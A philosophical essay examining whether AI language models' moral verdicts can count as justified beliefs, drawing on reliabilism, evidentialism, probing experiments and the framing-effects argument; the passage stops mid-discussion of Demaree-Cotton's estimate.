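# Whether the Moral Judgments of AI Language Models Can Count as Justified Beliefs

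## What the question asks and what justification requires

AI language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. People ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or whether it was wrong to lie to a dying parent, and the models usually answer. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, have long asked what separates a well-grounded opinion from a guess or a prejudice, and one can ask the same about a model's answers. They call a well-grounded opinion a *justified belief*, meaning a belief that someone holds on an adequate basis, whether or not it is true. A *verdict* is what a model outputs when someone asks whether an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy, and it may or may not express a belief.

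Suppose a woman tells a language model that a cashier gave her ten pounds too much in change, that she noticed when she got home, and that she kept it. She asks whether this was wrong, and the model answers that it was. The next day, in a new conversation, she describes the same events, but instead of saying she kept the money, she says she did not go back to the shop. This time the model answers that she did nothing wrong.

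The verdicts contradict each other, so at least one of them is false. The other may well be true, but its truth alone would not seem to make it justified. Someone who tossed a coin to decide about the ten pounds could also arrive at the truth, and most people would not consider the coin any more reliable as a result.

The same thing can happen with plain facts. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin when completing a simple sentence about the capital of Germany, but Hamburg when the sentence is more roundabout. An atlas shows which answer is wrong. No reference work can settle the case of the ten pounds, so whether the verdict is justified depends largely on how the model reached it.

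### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of human text. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Hila (2024) recounts the algorithm's history in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. The pretraining text includes sermons, advice columns, court judgments and long arguments between strangers about this sort of question, including some who think a shop is responsible for its own mistakes.

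Developers then train the model further. People or other models compare its answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to give answers that fit them. A tendency to call keeping the money wrong could therefore come from the original text, the raters' preferences or a written principle, and usually nobody can say how much each contributed.

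The last step is sampling. The network computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the first message gives a 0.7 chance of "wrong" and a 0.3 chance of "fine". If the woman sends that same message twice, in fresh conversations, the chance that the two verdicts differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. (Software that always picks the most probable fragment removes most of this variation.) So the opposite answers she received might have nothing to do with the wording, and she would have to send each version many times to find out.

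### Justified, true and known

A belief can be true but unjustified, like a lucky guess. It can also be justified but false, as when a patient relies on a careful pharmacist who has made a rare mistake.

Knowledge requires more than justified belief. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that meeting these conditions is not enough, using cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) treats as convincing. Fierro and colleagues retell a similar case, in which a man sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. He is looking at a dog, but a real sheep stands behind it, out of his sight. His belief is true and he has decent grounds for it, but he does not know that there is a sheep in the field. Showing that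 a model's moral verdicts can be justified would therefore not require showing that they can be moral knowledge.

When Fierro and colleagues apply the justification condition to language models, they require that the model or its inference be partly interpretable, which they take to mean that the model can provide a rationale. This requirement seems too weak, because understanding how an answer came about doesn't show that it has a good basis. For example, it is often very easy to see how wishful thinking led someone to a belief.

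The word "justified" can also apply where no belief yet exists. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that one can tell an undecided friend that she would be justified in believing something. On his account, this means that she could apply a reliable operation to her present state of mind and so come to hold a justified belief. Something incapable of belief could not do that, so this use of "justified", at least on Goldman's terms, does not avoid the question of whether models can believe anything.

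### Three accounts of justification

Goldman's own account is *reliabilism*. He noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people distrust, such as guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalization, produce many errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. So he proposed that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the share of true beliefs must presumably be well above half, though nobody gives an exact figure. The believer need not be able to defend the belief, or even remember where it came from. Because good reasoning can still lead to false conclusions when its premises are false, reasoning must mostly yield truths when it starts from truths, and the starting beliefs must themselves be justified. For a model's verdicts to be justified on this account, the process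 that leads from message to verdict would have to produce mostly true verdicts, whether or not the model could explain them well.

According to *evidentialism*, as Feldman and Conee (1985) define it in *Evidentialism*, a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the believer has at the time. This is a form of internalism, the view that justification depends wholly on things internal to the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains that some internalists count as internal whatever the believer can reach by reflection, while others count her mental life as a whole. Feldman and Conee also discuss a man called Alfred, who has excellent evidence for a claim but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. They allow that his belief is justified, since it fits his evidence, but deny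 that it is *well-founded*, since it does not rest on that evidence. For a model's verdict about the ten pounds to be justified, the model would need evidence about the case, such as whose money it was and how the mistake arose, and the verdict would have to fit that evidence. To be well-founded, the verdict would also have to rest on that evidence. A model that responds to the sound of "kept it" would be much like Alfred. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evidentialism and its Discontents* reports that Conee and Feldman's version allows only mental states to count as evidence. If a model has no mental states, then on this version it has no evidence, even if its text includes many sensible considerations.

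On a *coherentist* account, beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The best-known coherentist method in ethics is reflective equilibrium, proposed by John Rawls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from considered judgments, those she makes when she is informed, calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would account for them, then revises both judgments and principles in the light of rival theories and arguments until they agree. (Most interpreters read the method as coherentist, though some think the considered judgments have a modest justification of their own.) A model's verdicts on overpaid change would have to fit its verdicts on found wallets and billing errors, as well as the principles it states, and any conflict would require revising a verdict or a principle. Training on written principles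 is a little like this, but it adjusts verdicts to fit principles unless the developers step in, whereas in reflective equilibrium a firmly held judgment can overturn a principle. The woman's pair of verdicts might be excluded from the start, since another encyclopedia entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, lists judgments that are not stable over time among those to drop before the process begins.

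These accounts can conflict over whether a belief is justified. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. Through clairvoyance, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. According to simple reliabilism, his belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thought it plainly was not justified, and Feldman and Conee agree. A model that gave excellent moral verdicts but had no grounds for them would be in a similar position.

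Hila holds that language models lack reflective justification but approximate the reliabilist kind, because they reliably transmit information whose basis people have already worked out. This is plausible for the boiling point of water, but much less so for the question about the ten pounds, where people have worked out both answers and the training text contains both.

Reliabilism has its own difficulty, which is especially serious for models. Reliability is a property of types of process, and the process behind any verdict belongs to many types. The relevant type could be "answering questions", "answering moral questions", or "answering questions about small sums when the message contains the word *kept*", and a model could do very well at the broadest and fail every time at the narrowest. Goldman saw the problem and tentatively suggested that the relevant processes should be open to any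 subject matter. Taken strictly, this would make "answering moral questions" too narrow to count, and a model's moral judgments could qualify as reliable because it answers geography questions well, which cannot be what anyone wants here. Anyone who calls a model reliable about right and wrong has to specify the range of questions and how they are put.

### Losing justification, and having an argument to fall back on

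A belief can also lose its justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who spoons what they think is sugar into their coffee from a bowl labeled "sugar", then tastes salt. The taste is a *defeater*, information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two main kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, as when a visitor thinks there is a sheep in a field and the field's owner says there are none. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the grounds for the belief support it. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

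If the woman believed the first answer because the model gave it, the second answer is testimony for the opposite view. Together, the two answers also give her reason to doubt that the model's testimony is a good guide to the question. A well-known argument in moral philosophy treats dependence on wording as a reason for this kind of doubt.

During the second conversation, the model itself may have no record of the first, so it may lack the damaging information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, facts like this, which lie outside the believer's perspective, can keep a justified true belief from being knowledge without making it unjustified. Goldman's account is stricter. He considers Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but credibly, that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. Jones keeps trusting the memories, which are in fact accurate, and Goldman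 thinks he is no longer justified. Goldman therefore adds that a belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. Such processes include recalling old evidence but not gathering new evidence. A model could also reword the question to itself before answering, which seems to fall somewhere between the two, and Goldman's condition is too vague to settle whether the model is at fault for not doing so.

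Whether a belief is supported by an argument also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) defines a person as *inferentially* justified in a belief when her justification comes at least partly from her ability to infer it from something else she believes. A belief is *noninferentially* justified when its justification does not depend on such an ability. Many people would count the belief that torturing a child for fun is wrong as noninferentially justified. Some philosophers think there must be noninferentially justified beliefs, because otherwise every belief would need support from another, without end. Coherentists avoid this endless chain by letting beliefs support one another.

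The definition requires an ability to infer, but the inference need not actually be made. A one-word verdict could therefore qualify, provided that the model believes, for example, that money paid by mistake still belongs to the payer, and could infer the verdict about the ten pounds from that belief. Such an argument can support the verdict even if the first reaction turns out to be unreliable, whereas a verdict based on the reaction alone has no other support.

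### Four separate questions

Most of this assumes that moral claims can be true or false, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*. A sceptic who thinks nobody's moral beliefs are justified will think the same of any moral beliefs a model has, and can compare models with people only on how steady and consistent their judgments are. A non-cognitivist, who thinks "that was wrong" expresses an attitude or a prescription, can still ask whether the attitude is justified, but will need to define "reliable" as something other than "mostly true".

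Given that assumption, we can ask four questions about the model's answer to the woman. Does the model believe that she acted wrongly? Would its verdict stay the same if she described the evening differently? Is the verdict likely to be true? And is it based on whatever makes keeping the money wrong, if keeping it is wrong?

People often confuse these questions, but answering one settles little about the others. A program that replied "wrong" to every question would be perfectly stable, but it would also condemn her for returning the money. A model might be right about nearly every case of this kind because sensible people wrote its training text, even though considerations of property and honesty played no part in its verdicts. Another might be sensitive to the fact that the money was the shop's and still make mistakes when the case says she "did not go back". Nor does a long run of accurate,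 stable verdicts establish that a model has beliefs, and without beliefs it has nothing that could be justified in the relevant sense.

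## Whether a model's moral verdict expresses a belief

The model's verdict that the woman was wrong to keep the ten pounds can express a justified belief only if the model believed it. Whether it did depends partly on how models work and partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Three accounts of belief

On a *representational* account, believing a claim means having an internal state that encodes it and using that state to reason and to decide what to do. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states. The model turns each fragment of a message into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates the list at every layer of the network, using information from earlier fragments. The verdict expresses a belief only if something in these numbers marks "she acted wrongly" as true and that mark helps produce the answer. A model that printed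 "wrong" only because that word often follows "kept the money" in its training text would give the same reply without having the belief.

On a *dispositional* account, to believe something is to be inclined to speak, infer and act in certain ways. Someone who thinks the woman acted wrongly will say so when the question is reworded, will conclude that a friend who did the same acted wrongly too, and will tend to hand back extra change herself. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, describe a version that Kassner and colleagues devised for language models, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim, its paraphrases and its implications. This version covers only what a model says, but developers now also let models operate software. One could put a model in charge of a shop's accounts, have a customer overpay by ten pounds, and see whether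 the model returns the money.

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has whatever beliefs the most successful interpretation of its behavior attributes to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that some systems are easiest to predict if one treats them as though they had beliefs and goals, a strategy he called the intentional stance. For an interpretationist, the model believes that the woman acted wrongly if assuming so predicts its behavior better than assuming, for example, that it gives whatever answer the user seems to want.

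People are very quick to attribute mental states to things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which viewers saw pursuit and fear in the movements of simple geometric shapes. It also discusses the early chatbot ELIZA, whose users credited it with understanding because of superficial cues, and adds that chatbots with better conversational skills might only strengthen the illusion. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a model has moral views. It is less of a problem for interpretationism, which relies on successful predictions that anyone can check.

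### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

The most detailed proposal for finding beliefs in language models is representational. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behavior alone will reveal stable beliefs, partly because the usual ways of getting honest answers from people do not work on models. One such method pays a person for accuracy. She announces a probability *x* that a claim is true, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her real confidence is *p*, her expected payment is *p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²), which is highest when *x* equals *p*, so she does best by being honest. A model can't receive the money, and might not care about it if it could. (For moral claims the method would fail with people too, since nobody could settle the bet.)

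So Herrmann and Levinstein examine the model's internal states. Their main example of a tool is the *probe*, a small separate program that receives a model's activations, but not the text, and predicts from them whether the model takes a sentence to be true. They set four conditions for a state found in this way to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly correct on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Testing this requires questions with settled answers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this excludes much of philosophy, including the claim that humans have free will, and it would presumably also exclude the case of the ten pounds.

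A probe that correctly classified moral claims almost nobody disputes, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong, might only be detecting what most people would agree with. The same problem arises with facts, where being "believed by most Westerners" can coincide with truth across a whole test set. Researchers can test for this with facts by adding popular misconceptions and checking whether the probe labels them true or false, but any list of popular moral misconceptions would itself be controversial.

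Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy in every subject, which allows a more promising approach. If a model used the same internal state to mark "Paris is in France" and "she acted wrongly" as true, researchers could check that state on geography and then use it to find which moral claims the model marks as true. This would need *uniformity*, the condition that the representation work in the same way across subjects. The evidence from factual subjects is mixed. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark found a single direction in the activations (a particular weighted combination of the numbers) that tracked truth across distinct factual subjects. It also reports that probes built by Orgad and colleagues carried over between similar tasks but failed on very different ones. If a probe trained on geography failed on ethics, it would be hard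 to tell whether the model had no moral beliefs or stored them elsewhere. A non-cognitivist would expect a similar difference between factual and moral judgments even in people.

*Coherence* is much easier to check, because it doesn't require knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a believer should not accept both that it is and that it isn't. The state should also stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and it should extend to combinations of sentences. If a probe classifies "keeping the money was wrong" as true, it should classify "keeping the money was not wrong" as false. Its classification of "keeping the money was wrong and the cashier was careless" should be consistent with how it classifies the two parts.

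Probes have failed simple tests involving negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on factual claims, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about the level of guessing. Even a probe that passed might be tracking "most Westerners believe this" rather than "this is true", since the two can be roughly equally coherent.

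The last condition is *use*, which means the model has to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write. Researchers test this by altering the state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. In the moral case, they would push "she acted wrongly" toward falsehood and see whether the model also stopped advising her to return the money. They could run this test without knowing whether she did act wrongly.

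Accuracy is therefore the only one of the four conditions that requires moral answers, and a model might satisfy it on other subjects. Experiments are needed to determine whether any model meets the other three for moral claims.

### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers ran several experiments in 2026 to look for moral representations in language models. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three small models that had only been pretrained. The experiment used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. For each of six concerns, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The six resulting directions were clearly different but related, with an average similarity of 0.26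 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average for a comparable set of non-moral concepts was 0.013.

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. These probes reached 94 percent accuracy, and the paper concludes that the model represents the tension in a dilemma, "not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because the probes learned to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, not acts the model condemns from acts it accepts. They were very unlikely to find a judgment about the nurse even if the model had one. A state that encodes the concerns in her case, care and authority, is not a belief about what she should have done.

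Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, studied something closer to moral verdicts. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets of labeled scenarios for duties, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense, and trained a separate probe on each set in each of six models. In one large model, Llama-3.3-70B, the probes matched the benchmark's labels 95 percent of the time for virtue and 84 percent for consequences. Probes trained on duties worked partly on virtue, but those trained on common sense did little better than chance on justice, though their predictions were still confident. So these models don't seem to have one general representation of moral acceptability, which counts against uniformity even within ethics.

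Xu and colleagues also tested whether internal disagreement goes with unstable answers. Their conflict score multiplies the gap between the duty probe's probability and the consequence probe's probability by the confidence of the less confident probe, where confidence is twice the probability's distance from 0.5. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.2, the gap is 0.7 and the lower confidence is 0.6, so the score is 0.42. If they give 0.9 and 0.45, the score is only 0.045, because the second probe's confidence is just 0.1. They sampled ten responses per scenario and found that the models' choices varied more when conflict was high. They acknowledge that harder scenarios might cause both the conflict and the variation, and that their probes depend partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. The correlation also doesn't show that the models use what the probes detect.

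The best evidence that models use their internal representations of moral concerns comes from Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models and five moral concerns. They found the direction for care, for example, by subtracting the average activations for contrasting scenarios from the average for scenarios about care. They then added or subtracted some of each direction while a model answered a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the scores changed roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a related technique, changing activations to control how much a model's judgments depend on details of context, such as whether hostages are strangers or family.

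So moral representations can affect moral answers, which makes it seem much less plausible that a model contains only word associations. But care is a concern, not a belief that a particular claim is true. Strengthening the care direction is rather like making a person more tender-hearted, which might change many of her beliefs without being a change in any particular one. None of these experiments runs a more direct test, which would find the state that encodes "she acted wrongly", check that it persists when the wording changes, alter it, and see whether the verdict and the advice change together.

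### The case that models believe nothing

Such a test would not persuade Krzanowski and Lipińska, who define belief as a mental state of assent, in which someone takes a claim to be true. They argue that machines have no mental states and therefore no beliefs, so crediting them with beliefs is a category mistake. They also deny that models' answers can be justified, because justification requires reasons, and a model that sets out its reasoning describes how an answer came about without showing that the answer is correct. They think models instead have what they call "knowledgeS", a store of statistical correlations among pieces of text that people wrote.

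Their second premise is disputed. They defend it on the grounds that models work by statistical prediction and have no understanding or contact with the world. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to a similar argument, that a model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how the system does it. Natural selection favored reproduction, and in the process humans came to track the truth. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

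This reply does not help if assent has to be conscious, as Krzanowski and Lipińska's remarks on mind and consciousness suggest. But that requirement seems too strong for people. A sleeping woman still believes that stealing is wrong, though she isn't assenting to anything. Krzanowski and Lipińska also object that the four conditions concern internal functioning and not justification. That is true, but Herrmann and Levinstein offered them as conditions for belief, and a belief can be unjustified.

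Another objection is that a model's moral verdicts are not its own views, even if much is going on inside it. A model can write as a stern vicar or as a shoplifter. On this view, the helpful assistant that answers a plain question is also a character, and the opinion that the woman acted wrongly is the assistant's, just as Iago's opinions are his and not Shakespeare's. This fits work by Simmons on "moral mimicry", cited by Yu and colleagues, in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. It would also explain the two answers about the woman, if "kept it" led the model to write as a strict adviser and "did not go back" led it to write as an easygoing one.

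Shakespeare had opinions of his own, however, and playing a part does not rule out having them. If a model playing the shoplifter still represented theft as wrong internally, that would suggest it had a standpoint separate from the character's. And if the model played the assistant whenever no other character was requested, gave the same verdicts in that role and acted on them, a dispositionalist would have little reason to deny that these were the model's views. The objection is strongest against models whose default character keeps changing.

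Some definitions of knowledge would let us say that a model knows something without settling whether it has beliefs. Fierro and colleagues offer several definitions for language models. Some require true belief or justification, while others appeal to intellectual virtue or successful prediction. One, as Krzanowski and Lipińska summarize it, requires only that the model generate the statement. By that definition, the model knew on the first day that the woman had acted wrongly and on the second that she hadn't. Fierro and colleagues also polled 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether models can know anything, but a poll can only show how professionals use the word. Another weak notion is tacit knowledge, the kind that speakers have of grammatical rules they can't state. It requires a common internal cause for all the performances that the rule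 explains. A model might tacitly know that money paid by mistake still belongs to the payer if a single internal state caused its verdicts on extra change, found wallets and billing errors. Finding such a state would be a substantial discovery, and the state would be close to what a representationalist means by belief.

### Unjustified belief or no belief

A belief that changes with irrelevant wording may be unjustified, but a state that changes too easily may not be a belief at all. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that beliefs come only in largely coherent systems, and Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition is a milder version of this idea. A critic who cites a model's changing verdicts has to choose between the two diagnoses, because the same changes can't show both that the model has no belief about the ten pounds and that its belief about them is unjustified. If the model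 has no belief, its verdict still isn't justified, because there is no belief to justify.

Suppose someone writes the woman's story in 100 ways without changing any morally relevant fact, and gives each version once to each of three models. Model A calls the act wrong in 95 of the versions, model B in 70 and model C in 50. If we pick two versions at random, the chance that a model's verdicts on them differ is about 10 percent for A, 42 percent for B and just over 50 percent for C.

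A dispositionalist would probably say that A believes the act was wrong, despite the sort of lapses people also have, and that C has no belief about it either way. B falls in between, and the account has no sharp cutoff for belief. It would help to know whether B still tells the woman to return the money in the 30 wordings where it calls her conduct acceptable.

An interpretationist would look for whatever best predicts each model's answers. Assuming that A believes the act was wrong correctly predicts 95 of its answers, and it would be hard to find a better predictor. The same assumption correctly predicts 70 of B's answers, while a rule such as "answers *wrong* if the message contains *kept*" might predict 98. An interpretationist would then prefer the rule, unless the belief also explained much of B's other behavior. The belief predicts C's answers no better than chance, though the rule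 might still predict all of them.

A representationalist can't tell from these figures alone. A might be repeating a common association. C might have a steady internal state that marks the act as wrong, but give a reassuring answer whenever the woman sounds upset. Only its reporting would then be unstable, and C could have a belief, even a justified one, that half its answers fail to express.

B might also have a graded belief and be about 70 percent confident that the act was wrong. Answering "wrong" to 70 of 100 wordings does not show this, because someone who is 70 percent confident should remain so however the story is worded. If she has to answer in one word, she will presumably say "wrong" every time. If she instead answered at random in proportion to her confidence, she would say "wrong" about seven times in ten for *each* wording. B's answers might average 70 percent in that way,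 or because B always says "wrong" to 70 of the wordings and never to the other 30. Only the first pattern looks like a steady degree of belief, and repeating each wording many times would distinguish them.

Treating belief as graded makes some flips less serious. If rewording moves a model's confidence from 0.52 to 0.48, the one-word verdict reverses although the model's view has barely changed. But a move from 0.95 to 0.05 is a large change in view, and it remains serious even if belief is graded.

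### If models have only something like beliefs

Perhaps a model has at most a belief-like state. Such a state would encode that the woman acted wrongly, survive most rewordings and affect what the model writes next, but it would lack whatever else Krzanowski and Lipińska mean by assent. Most arguments about justification would still apply. Flips would still be evidence of unreliability, even if the verdicts had no belief-like state behind them. Goldman's reliabilism is about beliefs, but one can count true and false belief-like states in the same way. If the state depends on other states, such as one that represents the money as the shop's, one can also still ask whether the verdict rests on good reasons. The woman's decision whether to trust the answer hardly depends on whether the model believes it, since people reasonably trust thermometers, which have no beliefs.

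The concept of a defeater is harder to apply to models. Evidence against a belief matters because a believer can respond to it, so the concept would fit a model poorly if it kept marking the act as wrong whatever it read. Conee and Feldman's version of evidentialism applies to models only if belief-like states are mental states. Blame is the hardest to apply, because calling a model careless for believing what it does assumes that it could have taken more care, and having a belief-like state doesn't imply that.

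## The argument that judgments which shift with wording are not justified

Philosophers were debating moral judgments that change with wording long before there were language models. Their usual example is a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In 1996 Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people are more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the question is worded in terms of saving the five than when it is worded in terms of killing the one, even though they know in both versions that pulling it will save five and kill one. *Frames* are ways of presenting a case that differ in wording, order or narration but not in any morally relevant fact. A *framing effect* is a change of judgment caused solely by a change of frame.

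In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used findings like this to attack *moral intuitionism*, the view that some moral beliefs are noninferentially justified. By a moral intuition he means, roughly, a strong and immediate moral belief. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives his argument in five steps, which come to this:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know it, they are not justified without inferential confirmation.
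2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. In many circumstances, framing does affect our moral intuitions.
4. We ought to be aware of this.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.

There is good evidence for the third step. Psychologists once grouped framing with priming, the supposed effect of barely noticeable cues on what people think. Many priming results have since failed to replicate, but according to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing research still looks solid. Training doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found framing and order effects just as large among philosophers with expertise on the issues in question. Most of the dispute is about the second step.

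### Who ought to know

To apply the argument to a model, we can replace "moral intuitions" with "verdicts given without an argument", and assume that these verdicts express beliefs or something close to them. The argument's "we" is harder to replace, because a person who has an intuition is also the one who ought to know about framing effects, while in a model's case the one who ought to know could be the model, its maker or its user.

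The model's training text probably covered framing effects, but the model could know that people are prone to them without knowing that its own verdict about the ten pounds depends on the wording. Introspection may not help. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* describe a related argument by Regina Rini, who holds that even philosophers can't tell by introspection whether their judgments respond only to what matters morally. But if a model can reword the question to itself before answering, perhaps it ought to know that its verdict depends on the wording.

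The maker is much better placed to discover that the model's judgments shift with wording, because it can test thousands of reworded questions before releasing the model. But the maker can know this without the model knowing it. If a doctor knows that a patient's new drug distorts memory, but nobody has told the patient, an internalist would say that the patient is still justified in trusting his memories. The maker could give the model this knowledge by telling it, in training or in its instructions, that its verdicts on certain cases vary with wording. What the user ought to know affects whether *she* should believe the answer, not whether the model's belief is justified.

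A reliabilist can avoid the problem. Demaree-Cotton notes that the fourth step is meant to satisfy internalists, who think unreliability undermines a belief only if the believer is, or ought to be, aware of it. On simple reliabilism, unreliability alone undermines a belief, so the argument doesn't need that step. This version is the easiest to apply to models because it requires only evidence that their verdicts are unreliable.

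### How a contradiction reveals an error

The woman's two answers showed that when verdicts contradict each other, at least one is false, even if nobody can say which. Demaree-Cotton relies on the same point because there is no agreed list of true moral answers for checking the judgments of a human or an AI.

The two judgments in a framing effect do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different versions of a case. "Pulling the lever is wrong in the version about killing" and "pulling the lever is not wrong in the version about saving" conflict only because anyone who makes a moral judgment is committed to making the same one about any case that is alike in every morally relevant respect. Someone who thinks pulling the lever is wrong, for example, is committed to thinking it is still wrong when a person with a Scottish accent tells the story. Changing "saving" to "killing"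 is also morally irrelevant, so the judgment should stay the same.

A person usually gives only one of the two judgments, but would have given the other if she had read the other version. Demaree-Cotton calls such a process *modally* inconsistent, meaning that the beliefs it would produce in different circumstances conflict, even if nobody ever holds both. A model, however, can actually give both judgments in separate conversations.

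### The least error that flips guarantee

Suppose someone gives a model 100 cases, each in two frames, and asks each time whether the act was wrong. The verdict changes in 20 cases, a *flip rate* of 20 percent. If the truth does not vary with the frame, exactly one of the two verdicts in each of these cases is false. So at least 20 of the 200 verdicts, or 10 percent, are false. In general, if the flip rate is *f*, the average error across the two frames is at least *f*/2.

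The model could be right or wrong about the other 80 cases. Its total error is 10 percent if it was right about all of them, and 90 percent if it was wrong about all of them in both frames, which would make another 160 verdicts false. A model with a flip rate of 20 percent could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent reliable. The minimum is 10 percent because the only verdicts guaranteed to be true are half of those that flipped. A model that never flipped could be right about everything or wrong about everything. *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow 2016) makes the same point about people, who can also give consistently incorrect answers.

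With more than two frames, we can calculate a model's minimum error rate instead of just counting flips. Of the three imaginary models that each answered 100 versions of the woman's story, Model B called her act wrong in 70 versions and acceptable in 30. If she did act wrongly, 30 of its verdicts are false, and if she didn't, 70 are. Its error rate on this case is therefore at least 30 percent, which is one minus the share of its most common verdict. The minimum is 5 percent for Model A and 50 percent for Model C. For a set of cases, we average the minimums.

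Comparing B's versions only in pairs would give a lower minimum error rate. Two versions picked at random get different verdicts about 42 percent of the time, and half of that is 21 percent. The missing 9 points come from pairs in which both verdicts are "acceptable". These verdicts agree, but both are false if "wrong" is the true verdict.

These averages assume that every frame is equally common, but some may be more common than others among real users. If 95 percent of users choose the first wording and 5 percent the second, a flip rate of 20 percent guarantees an error rate of only 1 percent, though errors from flips could reach 19 percent. The calculation is the same whatever causes a flip, because one of two contradictory verdicts is false even if random sampling rather than the wording produced them.

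On a yes-or-no question, the commonest verdict always has a share of at least half, so the guaranteed error can't exceed 50 percent. As Andow points out, evidence of framing effects can therefore never show by itself that someone's intuitions are wrong more often than right. (If a model chooses among "required", "permissible" and "wrong", and spreads its verdicts evenly, the guaranteed error rises to two thirds.)

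### How likely the frame is to decide the judgment

Demaree-Cotton accepts Sinnott-Armstrong's first step but thinks the second needs more support, because a framing effect can be very small. If rewording changed one judgment in ten thousand, those judgments would be subject to a framing effect, but hardly anyone would call them unreliable. She suspects people overlook this because they reason that if one frame causes a judgment and another causes its opposite, only half of the judgments can be right. That would follow only if the frames had their effect every time.

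So she amends the argument. A judgment is *determined by a frame* if the person would have made a different and incompatible judgment had only the frame changed. The second step is now that moral intuitions are unreliable where they are *sufficiently likely* to be determined by a frame, and the third is that in many circumstances they are that likely to be. To defend this version, Sinnott-Armstrong would need to show how likely moral intuitions are to be determined by a frame.

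Demaree-Cotton estimates the influence of framing from experiments in which separate groups read the same case in different frames. Suppose 90 percent of people who read it in frame A say the act is right, but only 20 percent of those who read it in frame B do. She takes the difference to mean a 70 percent chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. Of every 100 people, she would expect 20 to say "right" in either frame, 10 to say "wrong" in either frame, and 70 to change their answer with the frame. She agrees that a chance this high would defeat justification.

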